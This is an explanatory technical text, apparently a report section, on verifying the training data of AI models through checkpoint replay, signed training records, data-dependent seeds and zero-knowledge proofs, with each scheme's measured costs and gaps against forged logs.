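Here $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights, usually the square root of the sum of squared differences, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. To test one step, the verifier loads $\theta_i$, trains on $x_i$, and measures how far the result is from the logged $\theta_{i+1}$. If the log has only every $k$-th checkpoint, the verifier makes $k$ updates before comparing.

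In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the verifier replays the few stretches of each epoch in which the weights moved furthest, rather than random ones, because someone who invents checkpoints will probably leave a jump between them. With 200 epochs of 390 steps, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one replay per epoch, the verifier repeats 7,800 of the 78,000 steps, or 10%. But it sees nearly all of the data, because each example has a 10% chance of being in the replayed stretch in each of the 200 epochs. A developer with private data would therefore have to trust the verifier with it.

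A thief could also start a log from the stolen weights and train for a few more steps. To prevent this, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. In experiments with two image classifiers, the test rejected weights after an average of seven updates for one model and a single update for the other. A developer who starts from an existing model has to supply a log for that model too.

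### Why the tolerance can't be zero

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the result. A program using 32-bit numbers that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because the format keeps only about seven digits. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. An accelerator adds up a huge number of products in parallel. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software often chooses the order by timing several methods and taking the fastest. The choice may differ the next day on the same machine.

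These differences are tiny in one step but grow over a run. Jia and colleagues measured them on a small image classifier, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. After a single step, the replayed weights differed by 0.001. After a complete run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, they differed by 0.955. A verifier who honestly repeated the whole run would therefore get a model almost as far from the original as one trained independently. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced the full-run difference to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Replay schemes avoid the build-up by restarting from the logged weights at each checkpoint.

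Suliman and colleagues compared two graphics cards, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The table shows the approximate distance after replaying one step.

| Replay on | Ordinary mode | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| The same card | $10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| The other card | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

Number formats with fewer digits, which speed up training, raised the error by as much as a factor of 1,000.

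The verifier therefore has to choose $\varepsilon$ carefully. Suppose it tests its own RTX 4090 and sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. An honest developer who trained on a V100 in deterministic mode could be off by $10^{-6}$, a hundred times the limit, and fail. Raising $\varepsilon$ lets the honest developer pass, but a batch the developer never trained on can also pass if its update falls within the larger tolerance.

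### False logs

Other researchers soon found ways to make false logs that took little computation and passed the original checks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that some of these attacks exploited the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights, because the statistical test was too loose to stop them. Others exploited the developer's freedom to choose or reorder the data.

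Data forging is a more serious threat to evidence about training data. The developer trains the model and keeps the genuine checkpoints, but replaces some batches in the log with others that would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. Kong and colleagues say that a dataset $D'$ forges a dataset $D$ if, at every step, some batch from $D'$ produces weights within a small error of the logged ones. A developer with such a log could deny having trained on a particular person's records, or claim, without retraining, to have removed their influence.

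Suliman and colleagues tested whether the published forging methods would fool a verifier who had measured the ordinary replay error, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. When every example in a batch was replaced, the weights from the forged step differed from the logged weights by at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary replay error in two of the three number formats, and by at least 100 times in bfloat16, the least precise of the three.

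Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much easier. In bfloat16, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the honest error and sometimes about ten times as large. Its size depended largely on how well the model had already learned the example. A well-learned example hardly affects the update, so a substitute is easy to find. Early in training, most examples still have a large effect. A developer who wants to remove a record from the log has to replace it in every epoch, including the early ones, and the forged errors varied over the run.

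Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't reliably fool an informed verifier, but they tested small models, and better forging methods may appear. They also studied whether two different batches could produce exactly the same update. In theory, there may be infinitely many such batches, but nearly all would contain impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white. They suspect that finding a usable one is computationally infeasible but have not proved it.

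### Proof of training data

Proof-of-learning was meant to stop anyone from faking a training log with less computation than training takes, but a developer hiding illegal data might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore posed a harder problem, proof of training data, in which a developer must convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. A solution has to work even against a developer who can use a great deal of computation to deceive the verifier. Their protocol is a collection of tests that they don't claim to be provably secure. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.

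#### A seed that depends on the data

The protocol takes away the freedoms that earlier attacks had exploited. The developer hashes every example, $d_1$ to $d_a$, joins the hashes to a random number $s_{\text{rand}}$, and hashes the result to get a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Public random-number generators turn the seed $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one comma in one document changes the seed, which gives different starting weights and a completely different order. If the developer trains on one dataset and later declares another, the checkpoints won't match the order derived from the declared dataset.

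The developer has to know all the training data before the run, or at least know each large instalment before training on it. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

#### The test for recent data

To find out whether the checkpoints fit the order, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, they measure the advantage as

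$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Suppose the loss on held-out text is 3.20 at both checkpoint 6 and checkpoint 7, while the average loss on documents from the seventh data segment falls from 3.21 to 3.15. The advantage (held-out loss minus segment loss) rises from −0.01 to 0.05, which suggests that the model trained on those documents between the two checkpoints.

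To test this statistically, the verifier can pick 100 examples from the segment and count how many show a larger rise than the median for the whole training set. If the developer has declared the wrong order, each example has an even chance of exceeding that median, so the count should be near 50. A count of 65 or more would then occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

A similar comparison with held-out text gives an estimate of the most declared data the developer could have skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out examples fall in the lowest tenth of held-out rises. If 5% of the declared training examples also fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about half of the declared examples. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth.

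#### Experiments and the gap they left

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in the larger models, though it weakened towards the end of training.

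| False account of the run | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data after it |
| Inventing intermediate checkpoints by averaging | No advantage on the data that supposedly came just before |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Too many examples with a small rise |
| Adding undeclared data to a segment | Unusually large changes in the weights, then replay |

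The new tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for the training run. The verifier samples 1% of the data and measures the loss about four times for each sampled example. Each measurement takes roughly a third of the compute needed to train on that example, so the total is $4 \times 1\% / 3$. This excludes replay, which takes about another 5.6% for one segment of the GPT-2 run, since a segment is an eighteenth of the run.

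Replay can catch undeclared additions that memory tests miss. When the researchers added 5% computer code or 50% extra web text to one segment, the memory tests didn't detect it, because a verifier can't test the model on documents it doesn't know about. Replaying the segment without the additions gave clearly different weights. But the verifier has to choose the right segment to replay, and a modest addition in a few places may not cause a jump that shows which one to choose. Choi and colleagues therefore accept that their protocol can't detect copyright violations or backdoors, which may require only a small amount of text.

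### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, released in September, move the replay to the developer's own machines and perform it during the run. They want authors of machine-learning papers to be able to prove what they trained on, so that readers needn't repeat expensive experiments. Their system has three parties:

- **The trainer** writes and runs the training code. It may be dishonest, and it controls the scripts, the data, the memory and the storage.
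- **The prover** is a program that runs beside the training code, records each step and repeats some of them. A small protected part of it holds the signing keys.
- **The verifier** reads the finished record, called the tape. It needs the model's starting weights but no accelerator.

#### The signed chain

The tape opens with a record of the time, a number unique to the run, and hashes of the starting state and the training program. One signed record then follows for each step. Leaving out some details, record $i$ is

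$$\tau_i = \big(u_i,\; H(\tau_{i-1}),\; vk_{i+1},\; \sigma_i\big)$$

where $u_i$ describes the step, $H(\tau_{i-1})$ is the hash of the previous record, $vk_{i+1}$ is the public key for the next record, and $\sigma_i$ is the signature. Deleting record 400 breaks the link in record 401. Each private key signs only one record, and the prover derives the next key from its hash. Since a hash can't be run backwards, a thief who obtains the key for record 500 can't use it to work out the key for record 400.

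At each step, the prover does the following:

1. It commits to the current weights, to the batch, and to the optimiser state (the running averages that the training program keeps between steps).
2. It lets the training program run, then commits to the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It hashes these commitments together with the previous record and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is no greater than the replay rate $p$, which was 0.01 in the main tests, it replays the step.
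4. In a replay, it runs the declared training program on the same inputs and compares the results.
5. It signs the record.

The trainer commits to the outcome in point 2 before the replay decision in point 3, so it can't cheat only on steps that will escape replay. The prover repeats the step on the same hardware, immediately after the original, which avoids having to choose a tolerance for results from someone else's graphics card.

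The system supports two frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, and both can already package a training step as a self-contained program. The prover hashes this program at the start and measures its size. Without a size limit, a trainer could hide a whole book inside the program instead of including it in the declared batches.

#### Sketches of the weights

Committing to every weight in full at each step would make the tape far too long and slow to produce, so Liu and Sharma have the prover commit to a summary. The prover multiplies each weight matrix by $Q$, a fixed random matrix with few columns, and hashes the product. If $Q$ has 10 columns, a row of 1,000 weights shrinks to 10 numbers.

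Some changes to the weights leave those 10 numbers the same, but they must alter at least 11 weights. A change $\delta$ to the row goes unnoticed only if $\delta Q = 0$, which is impossible when 10 or fewer weights change, because any 10 rows of a random $Q$ are linearly independent (none of them is a combination of the others). In every replay, the prover also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, and this check is more likely to find an altered weight when many have changed.

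For the optimiser state, the prover uses a different hash that works in rounds. Each round has at most a one-in-two chance of missing a difference, so 20 rounds would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it.

#### Finding a passage in the data

The prover makes two commitments to each batch. A secure hash of the whole batch feeds into the replay decision. A rolling hash then covers every run of $L$ consecutive tokens. Treating each token as a number $t$, the hash of one window is

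$$t_1 a^{L-1} + t_2 a^{L-2} + \cdots + t_L \pmod q$$

where $a$ is a fixed number and $q$ is a large prime. When the window moves along by one token, the software removes the first term, multiplies by $a$ and adds the new token, so it never has to process the whole window again.

Anyone can check whether a test question was in the training data by hashing the question in the same way and looking for a match. Liu and Sharma call this a membership query, while an exclusion query checks that a passage is absent. Their website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses an entry, so a "not found" result is more reliable than a match.

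An exclusion query is possible because the chain is meant to account for every change to the weights. If each step began where the previous one ended and followed from its declared batch, undeclared text could not have affected the weights. A Merkle root alone can't support that conclusion. However, the hashes match only exact sequences of tokens, so the query would miss a translated or reworded test question.

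#### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they added, removed or swapped training sequences without declaring it, while the prover replayed 1% of steps. The system almost always caught changes that earlier research suggests are large enough to poison a model, and detection rates closely matched predictions. The tests developed by Choi and colleagues did much worse and couldn't reliably detect additions. However, the attacks spread their changes evenly over the run, which makes them easiest for random replay to catch.

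A trainer might instead train honestly and alter the finished model. The matrix $Q$ is visible in the tape, so the trainer can look for changes that the sketch won't show. Liu and Sharma tried this on a 100-million-parameter model. They searched for weights that would change the model's predictions on chosen 64-token passages while preserving both its predictions on training text and the sketch. In one version, they allowed only changes with $\delta Q = 0$. The sketch still exposed every altered model they report, and trying to keep the sketch error down also limited how far they could change the predictions. Changes with $\delta Q = 0$ would be invisible in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors presumably made them detectable.

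Liu and Sharma also gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, and asked it to produce a valid tape for a model with undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. One attempt by one agent is weak evidence of security, and Liu and Sharma say they have not had a full professional audit.

The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Most of the extra time was spent copying the optimiser state to main memory, in case of a replay, and writing the tape. In a short trial with a smaller model, the training loss was identical with and without the system.

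A verifier can check a tape with only one ordinary processor core and a constant amount of memory, because it can read the records as they arrive. The tape gets longer as the model grows. These measurements covered 100 million tokens of training, about 1% of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. Nobody has yet shown the system working across the thousands of accelerators in a frontier run.

### How many false steps replay catches

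Suppose a run contains $k$ false steps, the prover replays each step with probability $p$, and every replay of a false step exposes it. The chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Steps replayed | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps | 300 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

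The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so at a given replay rate, a hundred false steps are as easy to catch among ten million as among ten thousand. This helps the verifier of a large model, but a dishonest prover can fit a lot of data into a few steps. A single batch in the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues had 491,520 tokens, so ten undeclared batches of that size could contain 4.9 million tokens, about as much text as 50 novels. With 1% replay, they would go undetected about 90% of the time. To catch ten false steps with 95% probability, the prover would have to replay about 26% of the run.

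The formula also assumes that a cheating trainer gets only one attempt. With an average of 100 steps between replays, a run with 100 false steps passes 37% of the time, so a trainer who could quietly discard failures would succeed in fewer than three runs on average. Liu and Sharma suggest that it would take about 100 full runs, but that figure is the number of steps between replays. To address discarded failures, the verifier in their formal model registers each attempt and rejects any that the trainer abandons. A trainer could still register again under a new number, so a leaderboard or regulator using the system should publish the failed and abandoned attempts too.

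The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is much weaker than the formula. It has to cover a false step designed to leave the sketch and the optimiser state unchanged, which a replay exposes only if the one weight it compares directly is among those altered. For such a step,

$$\Pr[\text{caught}] \ge p \cdot \frac{\text{weights altered}}{\text{all weights}}$$

apart from a negligible term for broken cryptography. If a trainer altered 11 weights out of 100 million and the prover replayed 1% of steps, the guaranteed chance would be about one in a billion. An ordinary undeclared batch alters most of the weights and changes the sketch, which is why the measured rates were close to the idealised ones. Whether a trainer could do anything useful with a step that hides from the sketch is a question for experiments, and the adversarial search on the 100-million-parameter model is the best evidence so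 far.

### The program on the trainer's machine

The verifier never repeats any training. It relies on the prover's signed statement that the replays took place and gave the right results, although the prover runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma offer two justifications for relying on that statement.

In the formal proof, the prover's protected part runs in a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof that it executed its program correctly. The guarantee then depends on standard assumptions about hashes and signatures. The formal proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which real accelerators don't provide. Related methods produce cryptographic proofs of the training itself, so they don't need replay.

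The practical version, which is much faster, uses an obfuscated program instead. Its code is scrambled to make the signing keys hard to find, and its security depends on the assumption that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the tape. A trainer who extracted the keys could forge a tape for any dataset, just as someone who stole a chip's attestation key could forge hardware reports. Stealing a chip's key requires attacking a physical processor, however, whereas the trainer has a copy of the program and can study it indefinitely. The prover also shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their defences against interference there as best-effort.

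Neither version checks where the starting weights came from, so a trainer could begin with a model that had already learned from undeclared data, as is also possible with AIBoMGen. The verifier receives the starting weights but could learn little from examining them. For a model trained from scratch, the data-dependent seed of Choi and colleagues would prevent this, because the verifier could generate the same starting weights itself. A fine-tuned model would need a tape for its base model. The tape also omits any runs that the developer never connected to the prover.

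### Signing the result of the check

When the website run by Liu and Sharma finishes checking a tape, it signs the result and stores it. The same result could go into a W3C credential, with the operator of the website as issuer and the developer as holder. The claims might look like this, with invented values:

```
"credentialSubject": {
  "id": "urn:example:model-a",
  "weightsHash": "sha256:9f2c...",
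  "startingStateHash": "sha256:be30...",
  "programHash": "sha256:c07e...",
  "tapeHash": "sha256:6d18...",
  "steps": 18000,
  "replayRate": 0.01,
  "stepsReplayed": 183,
  "proverBuild": "obfuscated, version 1.4"
}
```

A customer who trusts the issuer of a signed credential can rely on the replay check without downloading the recorded training steps. If the replays had a 63% chance of exposing 100 false steps, signing the result doesn't raise that chance. The credential should therefore state the replay rate, not just "training verified".

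A credential matters more for Choi and colleagues' protocol, because the verifier has to see the developer's private data, code and checkpoints. Customers can't repeat that check, so they have to rely on the auditor's signed statement. The statement would need to list the tests the auditor ran and the number of segments replayed, because an auditor who ran only the tests that need little compute could have missed any amount of undeclared data.

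The issuer can also revoke credentials. For example, if someone extracts the keys from version 1.4 of the prover, the issuer can revoke every credential that names that version, even though the old tapes would still pass all of the verifier's checks.

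## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With replay, an outsider has to trust either an auditor who has seen the developer's private data or a program running on the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either. The developer publishes a file showing that a computation on hidden inputs gave a stated result. Anyone can check the file with ordinary software, without seeing the inputs or repeating the computation.

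### A training step as a set of equations

A training step takes the current weights $\theta_t$ and a batch of data $B_t$, applies a fixed update rule $U$, and produces new weights $\theta_{t+1}$. The developer publishes commitments to the old weights, the new weights and the dataset ($c_t$, $c_{t+1}$ and $c_D$). It then proves that it knows weights and a batch for which all of these hold:

$$\mathrm{Com}(\theta_t) = c_t, \qquad B_t \subseteq D \text{ with } \mathrm{Com}(D) = c_D, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, B_t), \qquad \mathrm{Com}(\theta_{t+1}) = c_{t+1}$$

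The verifier gets the three commitments and the rule, but not the weights or the batch.

Proof software works with equations between whole numbers, so it first has to translate the update rule. Take a toy model with one weight, $w = 2$, which predicts an answer by multiplying the input by $w$. The training example has input 3 and correct answer 5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Storing the weight and the answers in tenths avoids fractions:

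| Equation | Values |
|---|---|
| prediction = weight × input | 60 = 20 × 3 |
| error = prediction − correct answer | 10 = 60 − 50 |
| gradient = error × input | 30 = 10 × 3 |
| 10 × new weight = 10 × weight − gradient | 170 = 200 − 30 |

The new weight is 17 tenths, or 1.7. A developer who claimed 1.8 would have to satisfy 180 = 170. A real training step needs millions of equations or more, including some that recompute the commitments. Cryptographers call the whole set of equations a circuit.

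Sending all these values to the verifier would reveal the data, so many proof systems encode the values as polynomials and commit to those. Two polynomials built from the values are identical if every equation holds and different if even one fails. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so the software only needs to compare them at one random point. With a degree of a few million and about $2^{255}$ points to choose from, there is practically no chance of picking a point where different polynomials agree.

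The random point usually comes from a hash of the developer's commitments, so a verifier doesn't have to be present during the run, whereas hardware attestation needs one to issue a fresh challenge.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer because training runs for a long time, every step depends on the one before, and much of the process is random. Systems such as Kaizen handle the long run by combining the proofs for many steps into one.

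### What the verifier no longer has to trust

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines three properties of zero-knowledge proofs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. It does not mean that a record lists every event. Soundness means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Like the security of hashes and signatures, soundness in most practical systems holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

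For training, the developer also has to prove that it *knows* suitable inputs, not just that they exist. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256. There are more 257-bit inputs than 256-bit outputs, so two inputs must share a hash, and anyone can prove this without being able to name such a pair. Similarly, a dataset that nobody has ever seen may match a published root and lead to the published weights, so its existence would be no evidence about the actual training run.

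A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need a signature to be convincing. The verifier doesn't have to rely on the developer's honesty about the computation, a chip maker's key, or the secrecy of a program on the trainer's machine. The verifier still relies on the cryptography and on whoever checked that the circuit describes the declared training. Some proof systems also need a trusted party to generate their public parameters, and if that party cheats, false proofs become possible.

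In the systems that Balan and colleagues review, privacy is also limited because the circuit reveals the training algorithm and the model's architecture, though not the weights or the data. They suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue certificates to the developers.

The name "proof of training" can also mislead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates proofs of every update from proofs that certify some property of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is in the second group, proves that committed weights reach a claimed score on public text, and the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But a model trained on pirated books could also reach that score, so the proof is not evidence about the training data.

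### Linking the stages

A proof of training covers only one stage of making a model. Balan and colleagues divide the whole process into six stages that could each have a proof:

| Stage | Input | Output | What a proof could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Signed files | Raw dataset | The files' signatures are valid |
| Preparation | Raw dataset | Training dataset | The declared filters and conversions ran |
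| Training | Training dataset | Weights | The declared algorithm ran |
| Evaluation | Weights and test questions | Scores | The scores belong to these weights |
| Inference | Weights and a query | An answer | The answer came from these weights |
| Unlearning | Weights and records to remove | New weights | The declared removal method ran |

To connect them, each stage proves a statement about its own program $F_i$, its input $a_{i-1}$ and its output $a_i$:

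$$\mathrm{Com}(a_{i-1}) = c_{i-1}, \qquad a_i = F_i(a_{i-1}), \qquad \mathrm{Com}(a_i) = c_i$$

The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each stage's output commitment matches the next stage's input commitment. The chain of three credentials has a similar handover check, but the companies there described their work in words, whereas each proof here shows that a particular program produced the stage's output.

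Balan and colleagues advise against a single proof of the whole process, although it would need no links. Developers would have to redesign the proof for each architecture and data format, and a service would have to prove the training again for every answer. A proof system that suits training may also be slow for inference.

#### When the commitments don't match

Suppose a lab publishes a valid proof of training that ends with the weights commitment `5d92`, and a valid proof of evaluation for weights committed as `b31f`. The proofs show that the lab trained some model as declared and that some model got the score, but not that they are the same model. The lab may have trained one model on clean data and evaluated another that had seen the test questions.

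The two commitments could also differ for an innocent reason. The lab may have committed to the same weights twice with different random strings, or the two proof systems may round the weights differently. Since commitments hide their contents, the verifier can't tell why they differ. The lab could also prove that both commitments contain the same weights, but Balan and colleagues doubt that this would be efficient. ZKAudit, a system they review, avoids the problem by producing directly linked training and inference proofs.

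They identify two main gaps. The first is the mismatch between proofs of training and proofs of inference. The second is data preparation, in which developers select training data from a larger collection and convert it to the form the training program reads. A proof may have to cover decompressing a photograph, for example, or running an AI filter that removes unwanted images. They found only one system that proves certain mathematical transformations used in machine learning. Another handles filtering and sorting but not training.

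Closing the preparation gap would help in the case of the data contractor whose filter crashed on one folder. If the contractor had to prove that it ran the declared filter on the entire raw dataset, it couldn't produce a valid proof for the faulty output. However, a filter that ran without errors but failed to recognise patient letters would still pass.

In one unlearning system that Balan and colleagues describe, a person can verify that a developer removed their record, but not that the developer deployed the new model. The person would also have to check every later update to make sure the developer hadn't added the record back. As of June 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that linked all the stages.

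### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Fine-tuning is easier to prove than full training when most of the weights stay fixed. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built a system around LoRA, a method that freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$y = (W + BA)\,x$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

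Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the base model, a root for the dataset, and a hash of a manifest. Each leaf under the dataset root covers a training example and its metadata:

$$\ell_i = H(x_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, \text{meta}_i)$$

Each example's metadata includes its source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. The manifest lists the permitted licences and preparation code, the rule for choosing batches, the optimiser settings, and the rounding errors allowed in the proof. The circuit checks its settings against the manifest's hash, so a developer can't declare one learning rate and prove training with another.

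Akgül and colleagues offer two ways to choose batches. In public sampling, a published seed determines which examples go into each batch, so a verifier can reproduce the selection. In private sampling, the developer hides the selection but proves that every chosen example is under the dataset root. Nobody else can then reproduce the selection, so they suggest using public sampling for some parts of a run and private for others.

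The manifest can also set quotas. Let $e_t$ mark the examples selected at step $t$, let $M$ sort examples into categories, and let $\gamma$ contain the ceilings. The proof for each epoch includes

$$\sum_{t \in \text{epoch}} M e_t \le \gamma$$

with the comparison made separately for each category. One ceiling in the experiments allowed 600 medical examples per epoch. If training had already used 580 and the next batch contained 25, the total would be 605, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for the epoch.

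#### Measured costs

Akgül and colleagues ran the main tests on a server with two to four 80 GB graphics processors, using sequences of 2,048 tokens:

| Measurement | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 s | 31.2 s |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Time to verify the final proof | 0.181 s | 0.183 s |
| Increase in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The proved models had slightly higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuned ones, meaning they were slightly worse at predicting text. Doubling the sequence length raised the proving time at rank 8 to about 40 seconds, while private sampling added only about 6%. The final proof was 4.1 MB.

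Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours. Combining the 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes more on four graphics processors. This delay might be acceptable for a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model twice a year.

The figures warrant some caution because the description of the experiments doesn't identify the base model or its size, and some numbers are inconsistent. A dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps per epoch, but the reported epoch proofs cover 10,000 steps.

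Like replay, the system needs a tolerance, because proof software stores fractions as scaled whole numbers and approximates some functions. The circuit therefore accepts any update within a small distance of the exact one. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate or another optimiser setting, the proofs failed at once. The tests did not include attempts to hide an effect inside the tolerance, and the researchers acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee.

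The proof starts from a public base model, so it shows how the developer changed that model but not how anyone trained it.

### A proposal for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof design for the largest training runs. The proofs are meant to replace self-reporting under rules such as the EU AI Act, which treats models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ operations as potentially posing systemic risk. Other researchers had earlier estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the resources used for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that developers could keep their overhead below 10%, mainly by proving a small random sample of the work.

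The protocol has six steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset root and the starting weights.
2. An auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
3. During training, the developer's machines compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and publish the roots in a hash chain.
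4. A device controlled by the auditor hashes the traffic between servers.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain, then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check.
6. The developer reloads the stored weights and reruns the chosen steps. It then proves that the chosen numbers match the specification, the published roots and the recorded traffic.

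The specification stays private to avoid exposing the architecture. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, and a public checking program reads the specification itself inside the proof.

#### Rounding and shortcuts

Earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation of training. This design would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the accelerators performed, including the rounding. Proving each multiplication and addition then takes about 90 equations.

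Exact arithmetic also allows a shortcut that floating-point arithmetic rules out. To check whether $C = AB$ for large matrices, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes far fewer operations than multiplying the matrices again. But in floating-point arithmetic the two sides add numbers in different orders and so round differently, and the test would reject correct results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead recompute 4,605 randomly chosen entries of $C$. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

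#### Limits on compute

The developer can also commit to a limit before the run starts, such as a maximum number of operations. Each proof updates a running total and shows that it remains below the limit. A developer who secretly used $\alpha$ times as much data as declared would have undeclared data in a share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of its steps. If the auditor opens the inputs of $Q$ random steps, the chance of catching this is

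$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

If a model was trained on twice the declared data, seven checks give the auditor a 99% chance of detecting the excess. If it was trained on only 0.1% extra data, the auditor would need about 4,600 checks for the same chance. The method is therefore much better at enforcing compute limits than at finding a few undeclared books.

#### Claimed overhead and tests

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their costs on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with an assumed training budget of $100 million.

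| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | about 0.33% | Estimated |

They have not yet proved a training step in this way. They have measured the slowdown from repeatable training and the behaviour of communication between processors. They list 13 open problems, and consider the riskiest to be a first proof of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, in native floating-point arithmetic for a model with at least a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They estimate that a working proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, provided there is coordinated progress on the open problems.

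The 0.33% auditing cost covers more than 10,000 small challenges but only ten complete training steps, so the detection rate is lower than one might expect. According to the security analysis, if 1% of the steps in a run were false, checking 1,000 steps would have only about a 0.00004 chance of missing them all. By the paper's figures, proving 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Checking only a compute limit could cost as little as $15,000 to $25,000.

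As with replay, if only one step is false, checking 1% of the steps gives about a 1% chance of finding it. Soundness makes it practically impossible to prove a false statement about a checked number, but it does not cover unchecked numbers.

#### Assumptions

The design depends on the auditor's network device because a developer could otherwise invent consistent commitments for a computation that never took place. The device has to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more, and someone has to protect it from tampering. It can't monitor communication between accelerators inside the same server.

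Silent hardware errors are a further difficulty because an auditor could not tell them from deliberate cheating. These errors occur when a chip produces a wrong number without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 of them.

The protocol covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the first two are increasingly important at the frontier, so even a successful prototype would leave out much of current practice.

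### Proving costs and model size

Balan and colleagues report that zkDL proved an update of a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proved one LoRA update of a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds. The table compares these results with the two cases above.

| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time | Basis |
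|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million | Full update on 64 examples | Under 1 second | Measured |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | LoRA update on one small batch | About 250 seconds on an A100 | Measured |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not stated | LoRA update, rank 8 | 16.8 seconds | Measured |
| Frontier proposal | 405 billion | Sampled entries of a full step | About 7 hours on 1,024 processors | Estimated |

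The systems used different hardware and batch sizes, so the times don't show how proving time grows with model size. VeriLoRA also keeps most of its model's 13 billion parameters frozen, so its result isn't evidence that anyone can prove full training of a model that large.

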